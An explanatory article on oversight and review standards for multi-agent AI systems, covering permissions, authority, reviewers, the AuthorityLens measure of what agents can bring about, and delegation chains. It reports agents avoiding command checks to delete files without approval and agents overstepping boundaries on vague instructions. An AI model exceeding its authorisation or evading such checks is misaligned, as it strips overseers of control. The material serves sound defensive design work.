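# Oversight and review standards for multi-agent AI systems with differing permissions

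## Agents, permissions and review

Oversight and review standards for multi-agent AI systems are an organisation's rules for which actions its AI agents may take, what evidence and how much checking those actions require, and who must approve them. Companies began to need these rules when they moved from AI programs that only answered questions to ones that edit files, refund customers and pay suppliers. An organisation may run several such agents with different permissions, so the harm from a mistake could range from a few wasted minutes of an employee's time to a large payment sent to the wrong bank account, depending on which agent made it.

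### What an agent is

An agent, as the term is used here, is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) that runs in a loop and acts through tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools and observes the outcome, then plans again. A tool is any software that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The model itself only produces text; a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. A developer can also add an approval checkpoint to the harness, which halts the loop until someone agrees to the next step.

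Other definitions don't require the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that no agreed definition exists and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. But the loop causes much of the difficulty in oversight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a user typically states a goal, and the agent picks the concrete operations as it gathers information. In the paper's example, an assistant must turn approved records into a report and deliver it. The assistant can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to it, and the user did not approve that disclosure just by approving the goal.

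### Why firms run several agents

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives four reasons for splitting work among subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts and that report back to it. A subagent has its own context, so a long search does not clutter the main conversation. It can carry detailed instructions for one kind of job, and a team can reuse it across projects. Its owner can also restrict powerful tools to particular subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* mentions a research subagent that can read files but not change them.

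Human organisations have long confined roles in the way described here for tools, by limiting each role to the permissions it needs and keeping any one person from both initiating and approving a consequential action. Reid and colleagues think that firms can extend these practices to agents. They also note that the comparison fails in places, because agents act faster than a person can step in, many copies of one agent can share the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

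In July 2025 Walmart presented four "super agents", which Fortune (2025) described as managers that route tasks to more specialised agents. Walmart's *All in on Agents* lists one for shoppers, one for staff, one for suppliers, sellers and advertisers, and one for software developers. Walmart grouped its agents this way because it had too many. According to IT Brew (2025), Suresh Kumar, the company's technology chief, wrote that multiple agents "can quickly become overwhelming and confusing" even when each is useful.

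Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The agents interacted mostly by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The main exception was programming, where coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, a router agent might pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time.

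### Permission, authority and autonomy

People often say that an agent is "allowed" to do something, and the word can mean three different things.

A permission is a setting that allows an agent to use a given tool or resource. Permissions are narrow; Zhou and Zhang observe, for example, that permission to open a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. They also distinguish permission from availability, because the rules may forbid an agent from using an available tool in a particular case.

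Authority concerns the decisions to which an agent may bind other people. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, define it as the power that a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. They call the holder of such power a principal, meaning a person, organisation or agent to which others grant authority and attribute its use. Their illustration is a bank that owes a client compensation. If the agent handling the case has no access to payments, the client gets nothing. If it has direct access, it can pay alone. A third design lets the case handler only request a payment and a separate payment reviewer only approve one, so the money moves when both take part. Both of them then hold permissions, yet neither has authority to pay unaided. (What an agent can bring about does not always match its settings or its job title, and the next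 section takes up how to measure the difference.)

An agent's skills and job description do not give it authority to act. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that knows how to compose a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place one. It also warns that instructions such as "you are a research assistant" may steer an agent's behaviour but do not set an enforceable limit. A firm that wants to ensure such an order is never sent needs a control other than the agent's instructions.

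*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from the agent's competence and the tools it has. An agent that runs unwatched all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous, though it can do very little, while an agent with many tools may still stop repeatedly to ask for its user's opinion. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases. The user need not be human, since one agent can call on another.

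For a shop's support agent, permission is the setting that gives it access to the refund system, and authority is the power to commit the shop to a refund. Its autonomy depends on whether it can issue the refund immediately or must wait for a supervisor to approve it. If a manager removes the approval step, the agent has more autonomy but the same permission.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a procedure they built for the oil company ExxonMobil to assess an agent's capability separately from its permissions. They compare an agent with an employee who is fully able to do a task but must still ask before doing it. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, which sets the maximum autonomy it may receive. They then choose a level at or below that maximum according to the possible harm, whether the firm can reverse it, and who is accountable.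 At the first and lowest of five levels, a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time. At the second, the agent gives advice and people carry it out. At the third, it acts under supervision. At the fourth, it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and at the fifth, people write only the policy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three levels. If the risk is unacceptable even at the first level, they recommend that the firm redesign the application before using it.

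### What a reviewer does

A reviewer is a person, a model or an ordinary program that judges another agent's proposed or completed action. Reviewers differ in when they check the action and what they can do about it.

The most familiar kind of review happens before an action. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every file change and every command. Its optional auto mode replaces many of those requests with a classifier model that checks each tool call for potentially destructive effects before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either questioning the user frequently or using an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or adjust. Designers can also have a program apply fixed rules to each action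 and call a person only when it detects a violation.

A reviewer can watch an agent while it acts and interrupt it. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people move towards this style of review as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change from approving each step to monitoring the whole. This is plausible, but the figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, and some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing a cautious default.

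Review after an action means reading the record of what happened and, where possible, undoing the action. Designers choose whether a person must approve an action, but *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. A programmer can usually restore the earlier version of a file, while an operator cannot take back a command that has already set off a chemical process. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know not only whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched their intention, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

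Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic sampled nearly one million tool calls by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. These figures come from one vendor, which used its own model to classify the calls, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. The percentages also give every call equal weight, whether it is a trivial edit or a bank transfer.

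As for what reviewers can do, their powers come in four kinds:

- A reviewer who can advise gives an opinion and leaves the decision with the acting agent.
- A reviewer who can block stops the action, and nothing happens in its place.
- A reviewer who can replace puts another action in its place, for instance a refund of $30 where the agent proposed $80.
- A reviewer who can escalate passes the decision to someone with more authority.

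Replacing an agent's action is a larger power than blocking it, because the reviewer's replacement can also be wrong and may need its own check. But a reviewer with too little power is of little use. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw a tool and roll back staged actions, since otherwise they may approve things without being able to intervene meaningfully.

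### Two ways for a review to go wrong

A reviewer can err by allowing an action they should have stopped (a false approval) or by stopping an action they should have allowed (a false block). An organisation can learn very little from a reviewer's record on only one of these errors, because a reviewer can avoid every false approval by refusing everything, or every false block by approving everything.

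*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people without a software background can write useful rules for agents. It measured both sides of the trade-off: how many of the required actions the agents completed and how much overreach the rules blocked. It also measured the number of prompts and the time people spent on them. Published claims about automatic reviewers often emphasize one side. Commenting on Claude Code's auto mode, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a reported result still left 11% of cases in which the reviewer would not have prevented the action. He still thought it was better than constantly asking a person, who tires of the requests and starts clicking "OK". Judging the trade-off also requires knowing the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops.

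### A retailer with four agents

How serious each error is depends on the action. In an invented example, an online retailer has four agents. The research agent has read-only access and writes short notes on products and competitors for the staff. The support agent can issue refunds. The coding agent can merge changes into the software that runs the shop. The payments agent can send money to suppliers.

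| Agent | Actions a day | Gain from a good action | Loss from a bad action | Bad actions to expect | Average daily loss with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,000 notes | $2 | $2 | 10 a day | $20 |
| Support | 200 refunds | $10 | $40 | 2 a day | $80 |
| Coding | 50 merges | $100 | $1,900 | 1 every 2 days | $950 |
| Payments | 4 payments | $500 | $49,500 | 1 every 25 days | $1,980 |

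The example assumes that one in a hundred of each agent's actions is bad. A bad note misstates a rival's price, a bad refund goes to a customer who was not entitled to it, a bad merge breaks the checkout page, and a bad payment goes to a fraudster. Real agents would have different error rates, but with a common rate, any difference between the agents comes from what is at stake and how often they act. The example also assumes that a blocked action brings neither gain nor loss. With a false block, the retailer therefore misses the gain from a good action, and with a false approval, it bears the loss from a bad one.

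For a note, a false approval and a false block cost $2 each. A false approval costs four times as much as a false block for a refund, nineteen times as much for a merge and ninety-nine times as much for a payment. Notes make up about 80% of the 1,254 actions in a day but less than 1% of the expected loss, while the four payments account for about 65% of it. A reviewer who checked every twentieth action, regardless of its source, would read 50 notes a day and see a payment about once every five days.

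The retailer needs to settle three questions before it deploys the agents. The first is what should count as evidence that an action is good, and whether the same rules can apply to a note and a payment. The second is how much evidence and checking each decision needs. The third is who decides when an agent and its reviewer disagree.

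## What an agent can bring about, alone and with others

An organisation that decides how closely to review an agent from its title or mode can easily check the wrong actions. OpenCode, an agent that writes software, has a mode named Plan, in which its main agent may not use the ordinary file-editing tool, and a mode named Build, which is meant for carrying out the work. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode could bring about exactly the same outcomes in both modes without anyone's approval, because Plan still left it other ways to change files. A manager who supervised the agent less because it was in Plan could therefore miss changes to files.

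Review should be based on an agent's realised authority, meaning the outcomes it can bring about, alone or with others, regardless of what its settings are called. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published AuthorityLens, a method intended to measure this authority.

### Counting who must take part

The method starts from a portfolio, a fixed list of outcomes that matter. An outcome is a finished result, however the agents reach it. In the bank described earlier, the outcome is that compensation arrives in the client's account. Requesting and approving the payment are steps toward that outcome.

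For each outcome, the assessor looks for the groups of principals who can produce it. A group is sufficient if the system's rules let its members produce the outcome without anyone else's help. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if losing any one member would make it insufficient. When the bank's case handler can pay alone, the handler is a minimal coalition of one. A group made up of the handler and a colleague who only receives a copy of the payment is sufficient but not minimal, because the handler does not need the colleague. In the design that adds a payment reviewer, the minimal coalition is the handler and the reviewer.

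Agents start and stop while a system runs, so Chen and colleagues hold the settings fixed and consider every state those settings permit. They count an outcome as one an agent can produce alone if the agent can do so in at least one of those states.

They then calculate three measures. Let N be the number of outcomes in the portfolio and R the number that the system can produce. For an outcome x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition, and let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the principal p.

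- System Authority is the share of the portfolio that the system can produce at all: v = R / N.
- Authority Separation is the average number of principals who must act together: m̄ = Σ m(x) / R, summed over the R outcomes that the system can produce.
- Principal Authority is how much one principal can bring about: a(p) = Σ (1 / d(p, x)) / N, summed over the whole portfolio.

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it has no part in any minimal coalition. The score depends only on the smallest minimal coalition the principal belongs to. An agent that can move money unaided therefore scores 1 for that outcome, even if it has ten other ways to move money that need approval.

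With the arrival of the compensation as the only outcome in the portfolio, the bank's three designs score as follows:

| Design | Minimal coalition | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler | Payment reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler has no access to payments | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 | – |
| Handler can pay directly | Handler | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Handler requests, reviewer approves | Handler and reviewer | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

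Giving the handler access to payments raises System Authority, because the bank can now compensate the client. Adding the reviewer raises Authority Separation but doesn't change System Authority.

The same arithmetic applies to the online retailer from the previous section. Suppose its portfolio has four outcomes: a note reaches the staff, a refund reaches a customer, a change goes live in the shop's software, and money reaches a supplier. If each of the four agents can produce its own outcome alone, System Authority and Authority Separation are both 1, and each agent has a Principal Authority of 1/4. If the retailer then requires a reviewer for payments, it can still pay its suppliers, but Authority Separation rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. The payments agent's Principal Authority falls to 1/8, and the reviewer also gets 1/8.

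Now suppose the coding agent can also change the program that sends the payments, without review. The coding agent alone is then another minimal coalition for moving money to a supplier. The payments agent still needs its reviewer and still scores 1/8, but Authority Separation drops back to 1, and the coding agent's score doubles to 1/2. If the retailer reviewed only the payments agent, the coding agent could still move money on its own.

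### Results for three programming agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their portfolio, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes in seven themes. The largest theme is files and content (146 outcomes), and others include applications and business records (62) and identity and access (57). Each outcome has a strict test of completion. For example, to replace a password or key, an agent must activate the new one and retire the old one.

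The team read the source code of fixed versions of the three products and ran experiments in simulated environments with synthetic data. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, so the results show what becomes possible when a reviewer agrees. The table counts outcomes by the minimum number of principals each requires.

| Configuration | One alone | Two together | Three together | Out of reach | Average needed |
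|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval or Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
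| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 already possible with approvals, far fewer than its name suggests. Its larger effect is to remove the need for a second participant. With approvals, the assistant can realise 53% of the possible outcomes alone, and the other 279 require a second participant. Under Full Access, the assistant can realise every outcome alone.

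The assistant's Principal Authority changes in the same way. When Codex asks its user for approval, the assistant produces 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. The user scores (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. Under Full Access, the assistant scores 1.

In the "Approve for me" mode, a second model replaces the user as reviewer, but it can also act on its own. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that this reviewer could produce unaided, 104 of which involved only reading information. A firm that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore check what that model can do besides approve and refuse.

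Modes with the same name can also work differently in different products. Gemini's Plan mode removes the tool for running general commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. In OpenCode's Plan mode, the number stays at 537. The averages also need careful interpretation. Gemini's Plan mode is much more restrictive than its Default mode, but its average is far lower, at 1.09 compared with 1.86, because most of the few outcomes it leaves possible need no approval.

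Some restrictions in Codex and OpenCode also failed to block actions they seemed to block, because an agent could avoid a check on its commands. Codex runs programs in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, so an agent that avoided the check could delete files in its own workspace without review but still needed approval to delete files elsewhere. OpenCode doesn't sandbox its commands, so an agent could delete files outside its workspace without approval. Chen and colleagues reported the findings privately to both developers on September 25, 2026, and left the working sequences out of their paper. They note that neither report implies that the developers have confirmed the problem.

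### Replication and separation

Adding an agent to a system can have two different effects. Under replication, the new agent holds the same power as an existing one, and either can act alone. Under separation, the existing agent can no longer act unless the new one takes part.

If the retailer starts a second payments agent with the same access as the first, it replicates the authority. Each agent scores 1 on the outcome of paying a supplier, and a mistake by either can send money to a fraudster. If the second agent must approve what the first proposes, each scores 1/2. The scores need not add up to 1, because each measures what one principal could do, not its share of a fixed amount of power.

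Helper agents in all three products replicated authority to some degree. Every helper that Codex's assistant starts scored the same as the assistant, 0.764 with approvals and 1 under Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to look through a codebase, but it scored 0.896, the same as the main agent, so it could produce all 537 outcomes alone. The authority of Gemini's helpers matched their jobs more closely. Its Investigator scored 0.115 without Model Review, and the helper that answers questions about the program scored 0.

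Gemini's Model Review is an example of separation because it adds a model that must approve nearly every action. In Yolo mode, where the user approves almost nothing, turning on Model Review lowered the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gave the reviewer a score of 0.450. All but 11 of the outcomes the assistant had produced alone now required two participants.

Adding agents may add checks, or it may only increase the number of agents that can do damage. The retailer can tell which by asking, for each agent, whether the payment would still go through if that agent did nothing.

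### What the measure leaves out

AuthorityLens counts possible outcomes and does not estimate how often they will happen or how much harm they would do. All 599 outcomes have equal weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as exposing a password. Chen and colleagues present equal weighting as a convention and say assessors may use other weights.

If the retailer weights all outcomes equally, requiring a reviewer for research notes raises Authority Separation from 1 to 1.25, the same as requiring one for payments. But payments account for about 65% of the retailer's expected loss, and notes for less than 1%. If the retailer weights each outcome by its share of that loss, a reviewer for payments raises the measure to about 1.65, while a reviewer for notes raises it only to about 1.01. The loss-weighted figures are more useful for deciding where to put a reviewer, but their accuracy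 depends on the retailer's loss estimates.

The measure also treats every reviewer as equally good. A reviewer who reads each request carefully and one who approves everything each count as one participant, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. Two models with the same flaw count as two principals even if both would miss the same fraudulent invoice. Authority Separation therefore counts the agreements a system requires but does not measure how much protection they provide.

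An assessor also cannot be sure of having found every way to reach an outcome. An overlooked route could make more outcomes possible or let fewer principals achieve them. The published System Authority figures are therefore minimums, and the published number of participants needed for each outcome is a maximum. Principal Authority scores are not guaranteed to be minimums or maximums, because a newly found route could raise one agent's score and make a reviewer unnecessary. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and such software changes often.

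Despite these limits, an organisation should apply the measure before it estimates probabilities or costs. If the coding agent can move money without anyone's agreement, it doesn't matter how good the payments reviewer is.

### Least privilege and separation of duty

The ideas behind the measure go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which described a principal as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. Its design principles include least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job needs. Another is separation of privilege, the idea that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one.

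Commercial organisations apply the second idea by dividing sensitive tasks among several people, which is called separation of duty. Chen and colleagues trace its technical form to a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson that compared commercial and military security policies. Later researchers showed that fixed permissions may not be enough to guarantee separation, because it can also depend on the history of a task. For example, a clerk may be allowed to both request and approve payments, but the firm still needs to stop the clerk from approving their own requests.

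Least privilege and separation of duty solve different problems. The retailer applies least privilege when it gives the research agent no access to refunds, because the agent does not need it to write notes on competitors. Some agent has to be able to make supplier payments, however, so the retailer needs separation of duty to protect those.

The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin when the agent chooses its plan. In their report-writing example, an assistant's plan to use the hosted service may need every permission it requests, even though local processing would have worked as well. They recommend that an agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. A reviewer who sees only the first plan can confirm that it needs the requested permissions,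 but can't tell that the task could be done without them.

### Why delegated authority should only narrow

In delegation, one principal gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. Least privilege implies that the recipient should get only the authority its part of the task requires. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a bank's planning agent, which is allowed to read the bank's cash forecasts and must produce a daily summary. The planning agent asks one agent to draw charts and another to review the text. The charting agent does not need the raw account data, and the reviewing agent does not need the forecasting model. If the planning agent passes along everything it has, both get access that nobody decided to give them.

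The article calls such access a "ghost permission", because it exists in practice and in no authorisation system. It can spread through a chain in which every step seems reasonable. In another of the article's examples, an agent with access to quarterly revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the picture. The figures have now left the company, although no one approved that. (A later section deals with harm that arises from a combination of acceptable steps.)

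The article calls for each recipient to have strictly fewer permissions than the agent that delegates to it. This seems too strong, because an agent with a single permission could never hand over its task, even to an identical replacement. Least privilege implies that a recipient should get only the authority that the delegator has and the task requires.

Even this rule covers only the authority that the delegator passes on. O'Reilly's article also describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make it. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank, so the last agent in the chain has more authority than the one before it. This is safe if the banking agent checks that each request comes from an authorised bookkeeper and that the bookkeeper got it from an authorised payer. Otherwise an outsider could persuade the banking agent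 to misuse its valid credentials, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

### Recording a delegation

To enforce narrowing, a system needs a record of who gave what authority to whom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests "delegation capability tokens", pieces of data that an agent presents to gain access. The delegating agent would attach cryptographically protected restrictions to a token, for instance that the holder may use a document store only to read one project's folder. Each agent in a chain could add restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove earlier ones. This would limit the damage from a mistake or break-in at the end of a long chain.

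They would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For sensitive systems, an agent would get access only for the duration of a task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its tokens and any it had passed on. They consider the protocols in use inadequate for this. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. Agent2Agent, through which agents give each other tasks, accepts a report that a task is complete without requiring proof. AP2, a payment protocol, has signed mandates that cap what an agent may spend, but no way to check the work paid for.

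*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design but reports no experiments. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, built and timed a working system at Huawei. The system stores delegations as links in a graph that connects people, agents and resources. A basic grant can be unconditional or limited by resource, condition or time period. A firm can also limit how many times agents may pass a grant on, or require several people to approve it.

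In one system, an agent may use a document only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may use the document, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to. Suppose Bob may read a folder of engineering designs and delegates that access to an agent for one hour. The agent can read the folder while it is working in the engineering department's area. It loses access when the hour ends or the session closes, although Bob keeps his.

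Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated assumptions, their system never authorises an agent without such a chain from a permitted person. It also leaves people's existing permissions unchanged. In tests on synthetic data, the median permission check in the largest case took under 7 milliseconds, up from about 5 without the added rules. The mean time more than doubled because a minority of checks became much slower. This delay is negligible compared with the time a person takes to approve a request, so it is a weak objection to checking every action this way.

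The proof establishes that Bob could have read the folder and that his delegation reached the agent, but not that he wanted the agent to read this folder for this task. For this reason, O'Reilly's article recommends that each grant record its purpose, though its author is developing a competing token system, the Agent Identity Protocol, and so has an interest in finding fault with existing ones.

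### What the proposals leave unsolved

A system that only lets authority narrow needs a way to tell which of two grants is narrower. This is easy when one covers a folder and the other a file in it, but harder when one allows editing a single budget and the other allows reading all of them. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering to each organisation. According to Zhou and Zhang, some other systems use a model to choose the permissions that fit a task. A signature on such a grant would show that no one had altered the permissions, but they could still be the wrong ones.

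Restrictions can also be lost as a grant moves between programs, even when every component works as intended. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would let the agent send anything to anyone.

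Valid grants can also add up to more than the delegator approved. If the retailer authorises one supplier payment and the payments agent grants two helpers one payment each, both helpers can stay within their limits and the retailer pays twice. Zhou and Zhang propose that each helper reserve the payment in a shared record before making it, so that once one has reserved it, the other cannot. But an agent whose request times out may try again with a different tool or amount, and the record may not show that the second attempt is for the same payment.

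Cancelling a grant can stop an agent from making new requests, but it does not recall a payment order the bank has already received or a document someone has already read. If the bank has not replied, the retailer may not know whether the payment went through, and should treat the money as possibly spent until it finds out.

Long chains also make it hard to say who should answer for a mistake. When one agent passes work to a second and the second passes it to a third, the first may have no direct view of the third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the second agent check the third's work and send back a signed report, so the first only has to judge how well the second checks. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. An agent has no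 money to pay for a loss, so its acceptance of liability is meaningful only if a firm or an insurer has agreed to pay. If none has, the agent should stop and ask.

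## One standard of evidence for every agent

When the retailer's payments agent pauses for approval, the reviewer needs rules for judging the request. The same rules can apply to a research note, because a standard of evidence defines only what counts as support for a claim and how strongly it counts. The next section covers how much support and checking each decision needs.

### Four questions about any action

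A reviewer can ask the same four questions about any agent's action:

1. What will the action do?
2. Who authorised it, and were they entitled to?
3. What is the worst result, and can anyone undo it?
4. Where does the support for these answers come from?

The list is a synthesis made here, not a published standard.

An action's name may not reveal what the action will do. A request to "update a supplier record" sounds like clerical work, but it could change the bank account that receives the next payment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a reviewing model with a rule for such cases. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewing model has to judge what the script does, not only the short command that starts it.

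The question about authorisation is whether someone approved the specific action and had the power to approve it. Agents often act without a good answer. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless but vague instructions for operating software systems, across 69 families of tasks. Depending on the combination of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs overstepped at least one boundary. The vagueness rarely made the agents fail, as they guessed what the user wanted and carried on.

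One remedy is to tie each approval to something that cannot change unnoticed. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a person approves an exact version of a plan and later an exact version of the code for testing. If the agent then revises the plan, the earlier approval does not cover the new version.

The question about the worst result covers both how large the harm could be and whether anyone can reverse it. A reviewer should not treat an agent's readiness to act as evidence that little can go wrong, because Ji and colleagues found that cues about how far the damage could spread barely reduced how often the agents went ahead.

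The last question is about the sources of the other three answers, which might be a bank record, another agent's summary or the acting agent's own guess. These deserve different weight. A reviewer should also check whether two pieces of support are independent. If two agents repeat a claim from the same web page, the reviewer has one source for it.

For the retailer, the answers might look like this:

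| Question | Note on a rival's price | Payment to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Tell staff that a rival sells a kettle for $30 | Send $49,500 to a particular bank account |
| Who authorised it? | The employee who asked for a price comparison | The finance manager who approved this invoice, payee and amount |
| What is the worst result? | Staff waste a few minutes before someone corrects the note | The money goes to a fraudster and the bank cannot recover it |
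| Where does the support come from? | The rival's web page, with the time the agent read it | The purchase order, the delivery record and account details confirmed with the supplier |

The questions are the same in both columns, but the payment needs more documents. The retailer may accept "unknown" as an answer about a note and refuse it for a payment, but in both cases the agent should record "unknown" when it doesn't know the answer.

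### The argument for common rules

The case for applying the same rules to every agent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The support for a claim does not depend on the rank of whoever makes it.
2. Agents build on one another's outputs, so a weak claim that one agent accepts can reach another agent with more power.
3. The rules of evidence should therefore be common to all of them.

Rank does matter to one of the four questions, whether an action was authorised. A finance manager can authorise a payment that an intern cannot. But the manager's approval can't make a forged invoice genuine, and a reviewer who treats it as evidence about the invoice has confused authority with knowledge of the facts.

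*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines excessive deference to authority mathematically. P(a | e) is the probability that action a is the right one, given the evidence e. A reviewer who follows the evidence picks the action with the highest P(a | e). A reviewer who defers multiplies each probability by a weight ω(a), which is larger for actions that an authority recommends, and picks the action with the highest product. Deference is excessive when the weight changes the choice and makes the outcome worse.

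Suppose the evidence gives a 70% probability that the retailer should hold a payment and a 30% probability that it should send it. If a manager recommends sending it and the reviewer gives that recommendation a weight of 3, the scores become 0.7 for holding and 0.9 for sending, so the retailer sends the payment. If the manager knows something about the supplier that the reviewer does not, the manager should say what it is, so that it becomes part of the evidence e and the reviewer can assess it like the rest.

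The second premise explains why the retailer cannot keep strict rules for payments and loose ones for notes. Suppose the research agent reads on a web page that a supplier has moved to a new bank, and includes the new account number in a note. The support agent copies the note into the supplier's file, where the number looks like a company record. The payments agent then uses the number to make a $49,500 payment, relying on an unchecked claim from a note that could do only $2 of harm by itself.

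Checking the account number just before the retailer pays is a good precaution, but the reviewer has to know that the number needs checking. If the research agent marks it as "unconfirmed, from a web page" and every later agent keeps the mark, the reviewer can see the problem. A common standard therefore requires all the retailer's agents to describe the support for a claim in the same terms, and to keep that description attached when they pass the claim on. The retailer doesn't have to verify every note.

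### Whether models defer to rank

The argument would have less practical importance if language models already ignored titles. Several experiments have found that they often do not.

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) asked pairs of models to rate how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model then saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. In one condition, both models were GPT-4.1-nano, but the instructions described one as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee. In about 500 trials, the "junior" moved towards its partner's rating 59.2% of the time and the "senior" 24.1%. When the instructions gave both equal status, the rates were 44.1% and 42.5%. Since the models were the same, the labels must have produced the gap.

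Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and concluded that differences in capability outweigh labels. The figures only partly support this. With equal status, the newer model moved towards its partner in 75.7% of trials, almost as often as the older one (77.9%). Calling the newer model senior cut its rate to 37.1%, while calling the older model senior lowered its rate only to 74.1%. Two different models may also disagree more often at the start than two copies of one model, which would give both more chances to move.

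Labels can make the "senior" agent more stubborn and others more compliant. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. In one experiment, they kept the text of the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o and one set of examples, the second agent's early verdict matched the first agent's opening verdict in 91.3% of cases when both were labelled "General Public", but in 65.0% when the second agent was labelled "Expert". With DeepSeek R1, the fall was smaller, from 93.8% to 85.0%. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents in authoritative roles keep to their positions and the others give way. Expertise labels had more influence than formal offices such as judge or manager.

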